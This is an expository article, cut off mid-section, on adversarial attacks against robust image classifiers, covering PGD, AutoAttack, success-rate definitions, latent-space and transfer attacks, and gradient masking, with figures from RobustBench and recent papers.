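# Attacks on adversarially robust image classifiers: why standard attacks fall short and how latent-space attacks compare

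## Adversarial attacks, robust models and how success is counted

An adversarial example is an altered or generated image that a classifier gets wrong but people still recognise correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2014. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, illustrates it with a picture of a robin. An ordinary network classifies the picture correctly with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, makes the same network misclassify it.

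The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on new adversarial examples generated at each step. Models trained this way resist the usual attacks far better than ordinary ones. This may be because few adversarial examples remain near each image, or because many remain but the attacks fail to find them. Telling which explanation is right requires some notation and care in interpreting percentages.

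### The classifier and the pixel limit

An image classifier $f$ takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a score $s_i$ for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$ measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose correct class is $y$. The loss is close to 0 when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without bound as $p_y$ falls towards 0.

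Most research uses two datasets: CIFAR-10, with tiny colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, and ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes. On each, a pixel limit ε caps how far any single pixel value may move. The images that respect the limit form the ε-ball around the original:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness per colour, so 8/255 allows a change of eight levels up or down, about 3% of the range. In *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that set up the field's main public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that the true class should stay the same within these limits, so no one has to check whether an altered image still shows a frog. They also acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

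The ball is too large to search exhaustively, even though it looks small to the eye. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted levels, so the ball can contain as many as $17^{3072}$ different images, a number with 3,780 digits.

### The attack as a search

An attacker therefore looks for the point in the ball where the loss is highest:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

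The attacker wants the classifier to make an error, which happens when a wrong class gets the highest score. The loss is a proxy for this goal, since a higher loss makes an error more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the loss rises when the probability of the correct class drops from 0.99 to 0.45, but that class may still have the highest score.

How an attacker searches for adversarial examples depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or builds adversarial examples on a stand-in model and hopes they also fool the target. Robustness tests normally assume white-box access, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the weights leak.

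The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set it out as a rule for moving from one candidate image to the next. Under a pixel limit the rule is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\right)\right)$$

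The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss. The attack uses only this sign, so every pixel moves by the full step size η in the direction that raises the loss, however weak its influence. The projection $P$ then clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a pixel starts at level 100, ε is eight levels and η is two. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108 because the clipping cancels every further step. If the sign flips, the pixel moves back down.

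PGD starts from the original image or from a random point in the ball, and its name usually includes the number of steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical of current practice. It reports PGD-20 and PGD-100 with ε = 8/255 and η = ε/10, so a pixel that starts at its original value needs ten steps to reach the edge of the ball. Each run follows a single path and can stall at a local maximum of the loss, so a failed run shows only that this path did not find an adversarial example.

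AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled to take such settings out of the tester's hands, runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. This variant of PGD chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and it then resumes from the best point found. It gets one run of 100 steps.
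2. Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a class score before the softmax). The attack aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time and tries nine of them, which on CIFAR-10 is every wrong class and on ImageNet is nine out of 999.
3. FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, again with nine target classes. It looks for the smallest change that pushes the image over the border into another class, and it succeeds if that change fits under the limit.
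4. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

The second loss deserves a formula, because later attacks borrow from it. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}$ and so on, the attack maximises

$$-\frac{s_y - s_t}{s_{(1)} - (s_{(3)} + s_{(4)})/2}$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the target class's score. The denominator cancels any overall scaling of the scores, so multiplying them all by a large constant does not weaken the attack. Square Attack guards against a related problem, gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that exist.

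AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. The model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after all four. The method has changed little since 2020, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four attacks, with the same losses and targets.

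Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly at every point of the allowed set. Computing that number exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. The accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, often a very loose one. The two bounds are close for one small network that was trained to be verifiable. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists its provable robust accuracy as 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack as 32.64%, so a better attack could lower the second figure by at most 0.4 points. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard has no lower bound for the more accurate models ranked above it, so how far better attacks could reduce their measured robust accuracy is unknown.

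### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with casting adversarial training as a min-max problem. With θ for the model's weights, it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search from the previous section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the highest-loss images that search finds. In each round, the trainer freezes the weights, runs a few PGD steps on every image in the batch, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The next round needs new adversarial examples because the old ones were made for the previous weights.

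No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses a short search instead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four ImageNet models, all trained against just three PGD steps at ε = 4/255. Even three steps make each weight update take roughly four times as much computation, because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. The model has then trained only on points that three steps can reach, so its behaviour elsewhere in the ball has to be measured.

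Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, still counts adversarial training among the most effective defences. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean (unaltered) images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard averaged 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

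### Two ways of counting success

A model close to that average, with 85% clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy, misclassifies 15 out of 100 test images before any attack. The attack adds another 32 errors. Its success rate is 37.6% if we count only the 85 images the model originally classified correctly, but 47% if we count every misclassified image out of the full 100. Both figures appear in the literature as success rates, and the gap between them is wide enough to make a mediocre attack look much stronger than it is.

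Guo and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. This definition does not specify whether to count images that the model had already misclassified. Excluding them isolates the effect of the attack. If they are included, the rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy, which describes the model's overall error under attack, including errors that the attack did not cause.

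Croce and colleagues include a test run on 50 images in the instructions for their software. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss fools the model on 19 of the 46, which leaves 27 correct and a robust accuracy of 54%. A run on the difference of logits ratio fools it on one more and lowers robust accuracy to 52%. Together, the attacks succeed on 20 of 46 images, a success rate of 43.5%, but the error rate over all 50 images is 48% because it includes the four that the model got wrong before the attacks. Plain PGD on the same images left robust accuracy at 58%.

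The study by Reznik and colleagues allows the same comparison for its four ImageNet models, on a larger sample of 1,000 images. The last two columns are calculated from the clean and AutoAttack figures.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct images broken by AutoAttack | All images wrong after AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 57.8% |
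| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33.5% | 50.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 23.7% | 39.9% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 21.8% | 37.7% |

The attack success rate against Swin-L is 22% or 38%, depending on the denominator. The choice of attack matters much less. Switching from PGD-100 to the full AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 1.6 points for Swin-L and by 4.3 points for ResNet-101, the weakest of the four models.

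The two counts can also rank models in opposite orders. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an ensemble called MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, while an older WideResNet-70-16, trained with 100 million synthetic images, has 88.74% and 66.10%. Attacks break a larger share of the ensemble's correct answers (26.8% against 25.5%), yet the ensemble misclassifies fewer images overall (30.3% against 33.9%). Without the clean accuracy, a reader can't tell from the success rate on correctly classified images which model makes fewer errors under attack.

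### How far standard attacks get today

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024 and trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack therefore succeeds on 21.3% of the images the model classifies correctly, which raises the model's error rate on all images to 26.3%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same list has a higher clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Madry and colleagues' 2018 model has 44.04% robust accuracy, about 30 points below the 2024 model.

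Progress has been slower on ImageNet, even though the perturbation limit is half as large. A copy of the benchmark's tables on the *robustbench* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, ranks a Swin-L model trained by a method called MIMIR first, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. The attack therefore succeeds on 24.1% of correctly classified images, and the model misclassifies 40.3% of all images under attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 again drops from 76.52% to zero.

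These standings are old but still current. The benchmark's code repository last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and in July 2026 Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. The standings probably understate the robust accuracy possible on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on a web-scale dataset and reports beating the previous robust accuracy record under the pixel limit by 11.4 points, also measured with AutoAttack. If that record was the 59.56% of another Swin-L in the table, the new model reaches about 71%. The new model does not appear in the Ecosyste.ms copy.

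RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has obtained, which is sometimes lower than AutoAttack's figure. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model, which adds an operator called MeanSparse to the leader, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, below the leader's. Bunzel ranks by the raw AutoAttack figure and so names MeanSparse models as the most robust on both datasets. RobustBench also excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test handles them reliably.

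Small differences between published figures may not be meaningful. RobustBench lists the Swin-L from the table above at 59.56%, while Reznik and colleagues report 62.3%. With 1,000 test images, the standard error from sampling is about 1.5 points, so a one-point gain on a different sample is very weak evidence that a new attack is better.

### Three things called "latent"

Attacks that go beyond PGD and AutoAttack are often called "latent-space" attacks. Guo and colleagues use the term for attacks that manipulate a network's internal representations. The term covers three procedures whose success rates mean quite different things.

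Let $f(x) = \psi(\phi(x))$ be the classifier, where $\phi$ consists of the layers up to an intermediate layer and $\psi$ consists of the rest. The values $\phi(x)$ are the hidden activations.

A researcher can change these activations directly by adding a small vector δ, then feed $\phi(x) + \delta$ into the remaining layers and check whether the answer changes. This diagnostic helps measure how sensitive the later layers are. But an attacker who can only supply images cannot set activations directly, and there may be no image in the ε-ball, or no image at all, that produces the altered values. The error rate from this test is therefore not an attack success rate.

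A hidden-feature attack changes pixels within the same ε-ball as PGD, but it maximises a quantity that depends on the hidden features $\phi(x')$ as well as, or instead of, the final scores. Its output is still an image within the usual limit, so its success rate can be compared with AutoAttack's. If it succeeds on images where AutoAttack failed, AutoAttack's estimate of the model's robust accuracy was too high.

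A generator-latent attack works with a different network altogether, an image generator $G$ that turns a code $z$ into a picture. The attacker varies the code and shows the classifier the result:

$$\max_z L(f(G(z)), y)$$

A small change in $z$ can shift an object's pose or change the background, altering thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255. Most attacks of this kind drop the pixel limit and produce unrestricted adversarial examples. Without the limit, there is no assurance that the class has stayed the same, so people have to label the images. Successful attacks of this kind do not lower a model's robust accuracy at 8/255, because that figure covers only changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

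The study by Reznik and colleagues shows how such a search works and how much depends on the human judges. Its generator, BigGAN, builds a picture from 128 noise values and a class setting. An evolutionary algorithm varied the noise and two numbers that blend a pair of classes, testing 22 candidates per round without using gradients. It searched for images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labelling the image class A and the other class B. Sixty participants then chose between A and B for the resulting 1,008 images. Each of the four classifiers in the table above matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

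The design explains part of that result. Two classifiers that disagree about an image cannot both match the person looking at it, so the average over the four classifiers had to be near 50%. The design did not force the four to score equally, though, and Swin-L did no better than ResNet-101 despite leading it by 20 points under AutoAttack. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. None of these percentages is an attack success rate in either sense above, because the researchers kept the most divisive images from several runs per class pair, and there was no original image whose correct classification an attack could overturn.

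## How adversarial training leaves attacks less to find

Attacks on a robust model fail partly because, for many images, no point in the ε-ball changes the classifier's prediction. A linear classifier shows how this can happen, because its worst case has an exact formula.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two classes and gives each CIFAR-10 image a single score

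$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i + b$$

It picks the first class when the score is positive. An attacker who wants to push the score down lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{3072} |w_i|$$

No other change within the limit moves it further. (Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 can only make the shift smaller.)

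If every weight is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 30.72, and a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker shift the score by 0.96, enough to change the predicted class of an image with a score of 0.5. Changing one pixel value moves the score by about 0.0003, but the attacker makes all 3,072 changes move it in the same direction. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by about 0.017, because most of its effects cancel out.

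Now suppose 100 weights are 0.05 and the rest are zero. The absolute weights add up to 5, so the largest possible shift is 0.16. An image with a score of 0.5 therefore keeps a score of at least 0.34, and no search method can succeed because no adversarial example exists.

The second classifier still has adversarial examples, but they are further from the original image. Dividing each classifier's score by the sum of the absolute values of its weights gives the smallest perturbation limit at which an attack can work, which is about 4/255 for the first classifier and 26/255 for the second.

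In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign reaches the worst-case point. A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so a search can miss the worst case.

### How training moves a network between the two patterns

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that ordinary training leads to something like the first pattern and adversarial training to something like the second. Their proof covers a two-layer network and artificial images made of patches. A few patches carry a strong signal of the class, and many carry a weak signal that looks like noise. The weights for class $i$ are then roughly

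$$w_i \approx A\,u_i + B\,v_i$$

where $u_i$ is the strong signal, $v_i$ is the weak one, and $A$ and $B$ measure how much the network has learned of each.

Early in ordinary training, each coefficient grows at a rate that depends on its signal's strength, raised to a power and summed over the patches. In the simulation that accompanies the proof, the power is 3, and each image has one patch of strength 2 and 15 patches of strength 1. The weak patches therefore contribute 15 and the strong patch 8, so the network learns the weak signal first and soon classifies the training images correctly. By then the loss is too low to drive much learning of the strong signal.

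Adversarial training begins the same way, and robust accuracy stays at zero for a while. But the simulated attacker can change a patch by 1.2, enough to erase a signal of strength 1 but not one of strength 2. Once the network relies on the weak signal, the attack cancels that signal in the training images and the network stops learning it. The strong signal keeps growing and overtakes the weak one near epoch 150 in the simulation.

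The theorem shows that almost no new image has an adversarial example within the limit. An experiment with attacks can't establish this, because it tests only the changes those attacks try. The proof relies on strong assumptions: the signals don't overlap, the weak ones are small enough for the attacker to erase, and the network has only two layers. Li and Li also trained deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images and saw the same shift from weak to strong features, but the proof doesn't extend to those networks.

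### Smaller gradients and a flatter loss

For a deep network, the linear formula survives as an approximation. Close to the image, the loss behaves almost like a linear function, so the most an attacker can add to it is roughly

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

The L1 norm $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient values over all pixels, and it replaces the sum of absolute weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the average of this norm on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For the robust models, they also split the images by whether a ten-step PGD attack fooled the model.

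| Architecture | Ordinary model | Robust model | Robust model, PGD-10 failed | Robust model, PGD-10 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The robust models' gradients are between 53 and 104 times smaller than the ordinary models'. Drawn as a picture, an ordinary model's gradient resembles noise, while a robust model's resembles the photograph, with the largest values along the edges of objects. To raise a robust model's loss, an attacker therefore has to change the outlines that people also use to recognize objects, and a limit of 4/255 allows little change.

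A model can have small gradients without being robust, though. When a classifier is extremely confident, its loss is almost flat at the image but can rise steeply a short distance away. For example, PGD-10 reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.25%. On the images this model still classified correctly, the average gradient was 0.03, about 400 times smaller than on the images the robust ResNet-50 still classified correctly under attack. But AutoAttack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to zero.

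Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore tested whether small gradients cause robustness. They trained a Swin-B on unaltered images only, adding a penalty proportional to the L1 norm of the gradient. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, this model kept 51.58% accuracy, compared with 56.12% for an adversarially trained Swin-B and zero for an ordinary one. So the penalty alone achieved about 92% of the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy with about 60% of the compute. The two robust models differ by only 0.4 points at 1/255, and the gap grows with the perturbation limit, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image is less informative about larger perturbations.

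The penalty works only if the gradient changes smoothly. On a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, clean accuracy fell sharply during training and robust accuracy hardly rose. With smooth units instead, the penalty worked nearly as well as adversarial training.

Flatness over the whole ball is harder to measure than the gradient at one point. Liu et al. (2025), in *AdaGAT*, follow a common practice and plot the loss around an image along two directions, one random and one found by PGD-20. Their training method gives a visibly flatter surface than the baseline, and they cite earlier work that links flatter surfaces to higher robustness. This is weaker evidence than the penalty experiment because the plot covers only two directions out of thousands, and the surface can look flat along the PGD direction just because PGD found a poor one.

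### Features that take larger changes to alter

The linear example predicts that adversarial examples for a robust model lie further from the original image. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured that distance on ResNet-50s for CIFAR-10. To exclude errors that depend on the quirks of one network, they trained four more copies of each model from different random starting weights. Their attack used gradients from the copies to look for the smallest change that fooled the original model. A change that works this way has probably altered something that all five networks rely on.

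On the ordinary model, the smallest such change averaged 0.013 per pixel, or about 3/255. On the adversarially trained model, it averaged 0.051, or about 13/255. The usual limit of 8/255 therefore allows the average change for the ordinary model but not for the robust one. However, the spread around the robust model's average is 0.024, so the smallest change is still within the limit for a fair number of its images.

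A second experiment raised the limit step by step, using PGD-100 aimed at one wrong class. This attack is weaker than AutoAttack, so the figures for the robust model are probably too high.

| Pixel limit | Ordinary model's accuracy | Robust model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 1.4% |

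PGD succeeded on nearly every image against the robust model when the limit was raised to 32/255. This suggests that useless gradients didn't cause its failure at 8/255, since they should have made it fail at 32/255 too.

Some of the adversarial examples PGD found on the robust model were still specific to that network. At 8/255, about 37% of the successful ones barely changed the output of the four copies, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary model at the same limit. Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs and found that they occur in sharp dips in the loss.

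Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that makes the loss flatter with respect to the network's weights, not its pixels. It removed many of the bugs and raised accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.013, and accuracy at 8/255 was 0.6%, so this kind of flatness evidently does not produce robust features.

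Researchers disagree about what adversarial training changes inside the network. Li and Li argue that the network learns different features, while Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that its features overlap less. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them share directions, which is called superposition. An attacker can then change many overlapping features slightly, and these changes add up to a large error in the feature that matters. In toy models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one.

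Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is indirect, because they had no way to change the overlap in a real network and see whether its robustness changed. They found that sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into separate features, reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet-18s more accurately than those of the ordinary one. Both accounts may be partly right. In both, an attack adds up many small effects, and adversarial training reduces the number of those effects.

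### Attacks that do not use the target's gradients

All the attacks so far use the gradients of the target or of close copies. Black-box attacks provide another check because they work without the target's gradients. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 of them against robust ImageNet models at 4/255. Its abstract counts eight defences, but its results cover nine models. Nine of the attacks are transfer attacks and four query the target, and two of those four also use stand-in models. None of the 13 uses a diffusion model to build its images, though some newer transfer attacks do.

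The first comparison tests an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on 5,000 images, using ordinary stand-in models. An attack succeeds if the model labels the altered image differently from the original image, so errors the model already made do not count.

| Attack | How it works | Success on ordinary ResNet-50 | Success on robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | PGD with momentum on a stand-in | 57.8% | 1.5% |
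| VNI-FGSM | adds a look-ahead step and gradients from nearby images | 68.0% | 1.9% |
| LGV | trains the stand-in further and attacks many versions of it | 90.1% | 1.3% |
| UAP | applies one pattern to every image | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | reweights ten stand-ins according to the target's outputs | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | searches the code of a network that generates pixel changes | 89.6% | 3.6% |

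Some of these figures differ slightly elsewhere in the paper, which also gives 2.9% for LGV on the robust model, but the drop is very large either way. Quadrupling the computing budget raised TREMBA only to 5.2% and did not improve BASES.

Square Attack, the random search, succeeded on 16.1% of images, far more than the others. White-box AutoAttack reached 43.8% on the same model. The ranking was the same for all nine robust models. On Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0% of images, Square Attack on 8.7%, and no other black-box attack on more than 2%.

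### A robust stand-in finds more

The very low transfer rates are due as much to the stand-ins as to the targets. An attack on an ordinary network exploits its large, noisy gradients, and a robust target hardly responds to changes in those directions. Djilani and colleagues repeated the transfer attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as the stand-in and compared it with an ordinary network of the same architecture. For BASES and TREMBA, which use several stand-ins, they added a robust Swin-B.

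Using robust stand-in models raised attack success against robust targets by about 6.4 percentage points on average. MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 0.5% to 8.9% on Swin-L, and that of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust stand-ins lowered success by 35 points on average.

LGV was one of two exceptions and gained almost nothing on robust targets. Its first step trains the stand-in further at a high learning rate. Djilani and colleagues tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack and found that the networks' robust accuracy had fallen to zero. GHOST only perturbs the stand-in's internal connections, which left the stand-in with about 52% robust accuracy, and the attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. The gain thus seems to depend on the stand-in staying robust. They also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust models' gradients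 are closer in direction to each other than to ordinary models' gradients, even across very different architectures.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale, with nine transfer attacks and 181 models. They report the error rate on all images, including those the model got wrong before the attack. The figures here subtract the error rate on clean images, which leaves the errors each attack added, and average the result over the nine attacks. The defended stand-in is the one with median robustness.

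| Stand-in | Target | Added errors, CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Added errors, ImageNet (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 71.4 points | 33.2 points |
| Defended | Ordinary | 20.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Ordinary | Defended | 2.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Defended | Defended | 9.0 points | 4.2 points |

The averages include some attacks that barely work on any model. The strongest combination on CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM with the median defended stand-in, added 17.2 points of error on defended targets, but only 3.4 with an ordinary stand-in. Tests that use only ordinary stand-ins therefore make robust models look much safer from transfer attacks than they are. In Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard, AutoAttack lowers the average robust CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 34 points, about twice the effect of the strongest combination here.

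Whether the stand-in is robust seems to matter more than how robust it is. Fenaux and colleagues used each of ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, as a stand-in. The correlation between a model's robustness and its success as a stand-in ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten models, a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports a conflicting result for ordinary targets. It tested transfer attacks on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the usual limit. Attacks built on robust stand-ins cut the accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for attacks built on ordinary stand-ins. On robust targets, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%, respectively.

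The larger limit may explain the disagreement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that at 16/255 an attack can damage an image's content so badly that many models fail, whether or not they share a weakness. They recommend testing at 4/255 and counting only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. Attacks built on robust stand-ins would be especially likely to cause this damage, since the stand-ins' gradients follow the outlines of objects. No one has tested that explanation directly, and the two studies also used different attacks and forms of adversarial training. The results of Djilani and Fenaux are the better guide for the usual limit.

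### What this implies about gradient masking

On the robust ResNet-50, AutoAttack, which uses the model's gradients, had a success rate of 43.8%, compared with 16.1% for the best black-box attack, which ignores them. If the gradients were useless but adversarial examples were plentiful, the black-box attack should have done at least as well.

That comparison was almost certain to favor AutoAttack, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack and gives it 5,000 queries per image, whereas Djilani and colleagues allowed 1,000. Comparing Square Attack with PGD alone is a fairer test. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that ten PGD steps lowered the same robust ResNet-50's accuracy from 63.99% to 39.98%, so the attack caused it to misclassify 37.5% of the images it had classified correctly. For Swin-L, the share was 21.9%. Both shares are more than twice those for Square Attack, so these models'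 gradients clearly do help an attacker.

A gradient attack can beat black-box attacks and still miss many adversarial examples. Masking can be partial, so that the gradient points only roughly the right way, which is enough to beat random search. The attack may also stop too early or maximise the wrong loss. Black-box attacks are themselves weak. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, and 1,000 queries explore very little of that space. Transfer attacks, which search on a different network, rarely find adversarial examples that exist only for the network being tested, like the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found.

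## When standard attacks miss adversarial examples that exist

Some models resist standard attacks even though they have many adversarial examples within the pixel limit. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on 49 published models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those.

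The component attacks often give different accuracies for such models. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack, with perturbation limits of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
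| Level-set model | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Model with a replacement training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all model | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient attacks perform within half a point of each other on Madry and colleagues' model, and random search does worse. On each of the other models, at least one gradient attack fails almost completely.

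### Saturated losses

The cross-entropy loss can run out of gradient. With $s_i$ for the class scores and $p_i$ for the probabilities, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x s_i$$

With only two classes, this simplifies to $p_t(\nabla_x s_t - \nabla_x s_y)$, where $t$ is the wrong class. The term in parentheses is the direction the attacker needs, and $p_t$ scales it.

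If the correct class leads by 2, $p_t$ is 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the lead to 20 and lowers $p_t$ to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Multiplying the original scores by 100 lowers $p_t$ to about $10^{-87}$. Networks usually compute in single precision, which can't store a positive number much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds $p_t$ to zero and the gradient becomes zero too. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would still work with a tiny gradient, but the sign of zero is zero and the pixels don't change. PGD therefore can't attack the classifier whose scores were multiplied by 100, even though it gives the same answer as the other two on every image.

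When Croce and Hein attacked the level-set model with 100 PGD steps, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

The usual repair is a margin loss, such as the one Carlini and Wagner proposed:

$$\max_{i \neq y} s_i - s_y$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient is not multiplied by a probability. However, the loss still scales with the logits, which is why AutoAttack uses the difference of logits ratio instead. On the models that Croce and Hein compared, attacks using the plain margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the ratio, and never more than 5 points lower.

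A margin loss can also fail because its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the wrong class's score and one that lowers the correct class's. If one part is much larger, the attack follows it and the other has little effect. Talluri describes Margin Decomposition, an attack built for this case that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Step sizes and unfinished searches

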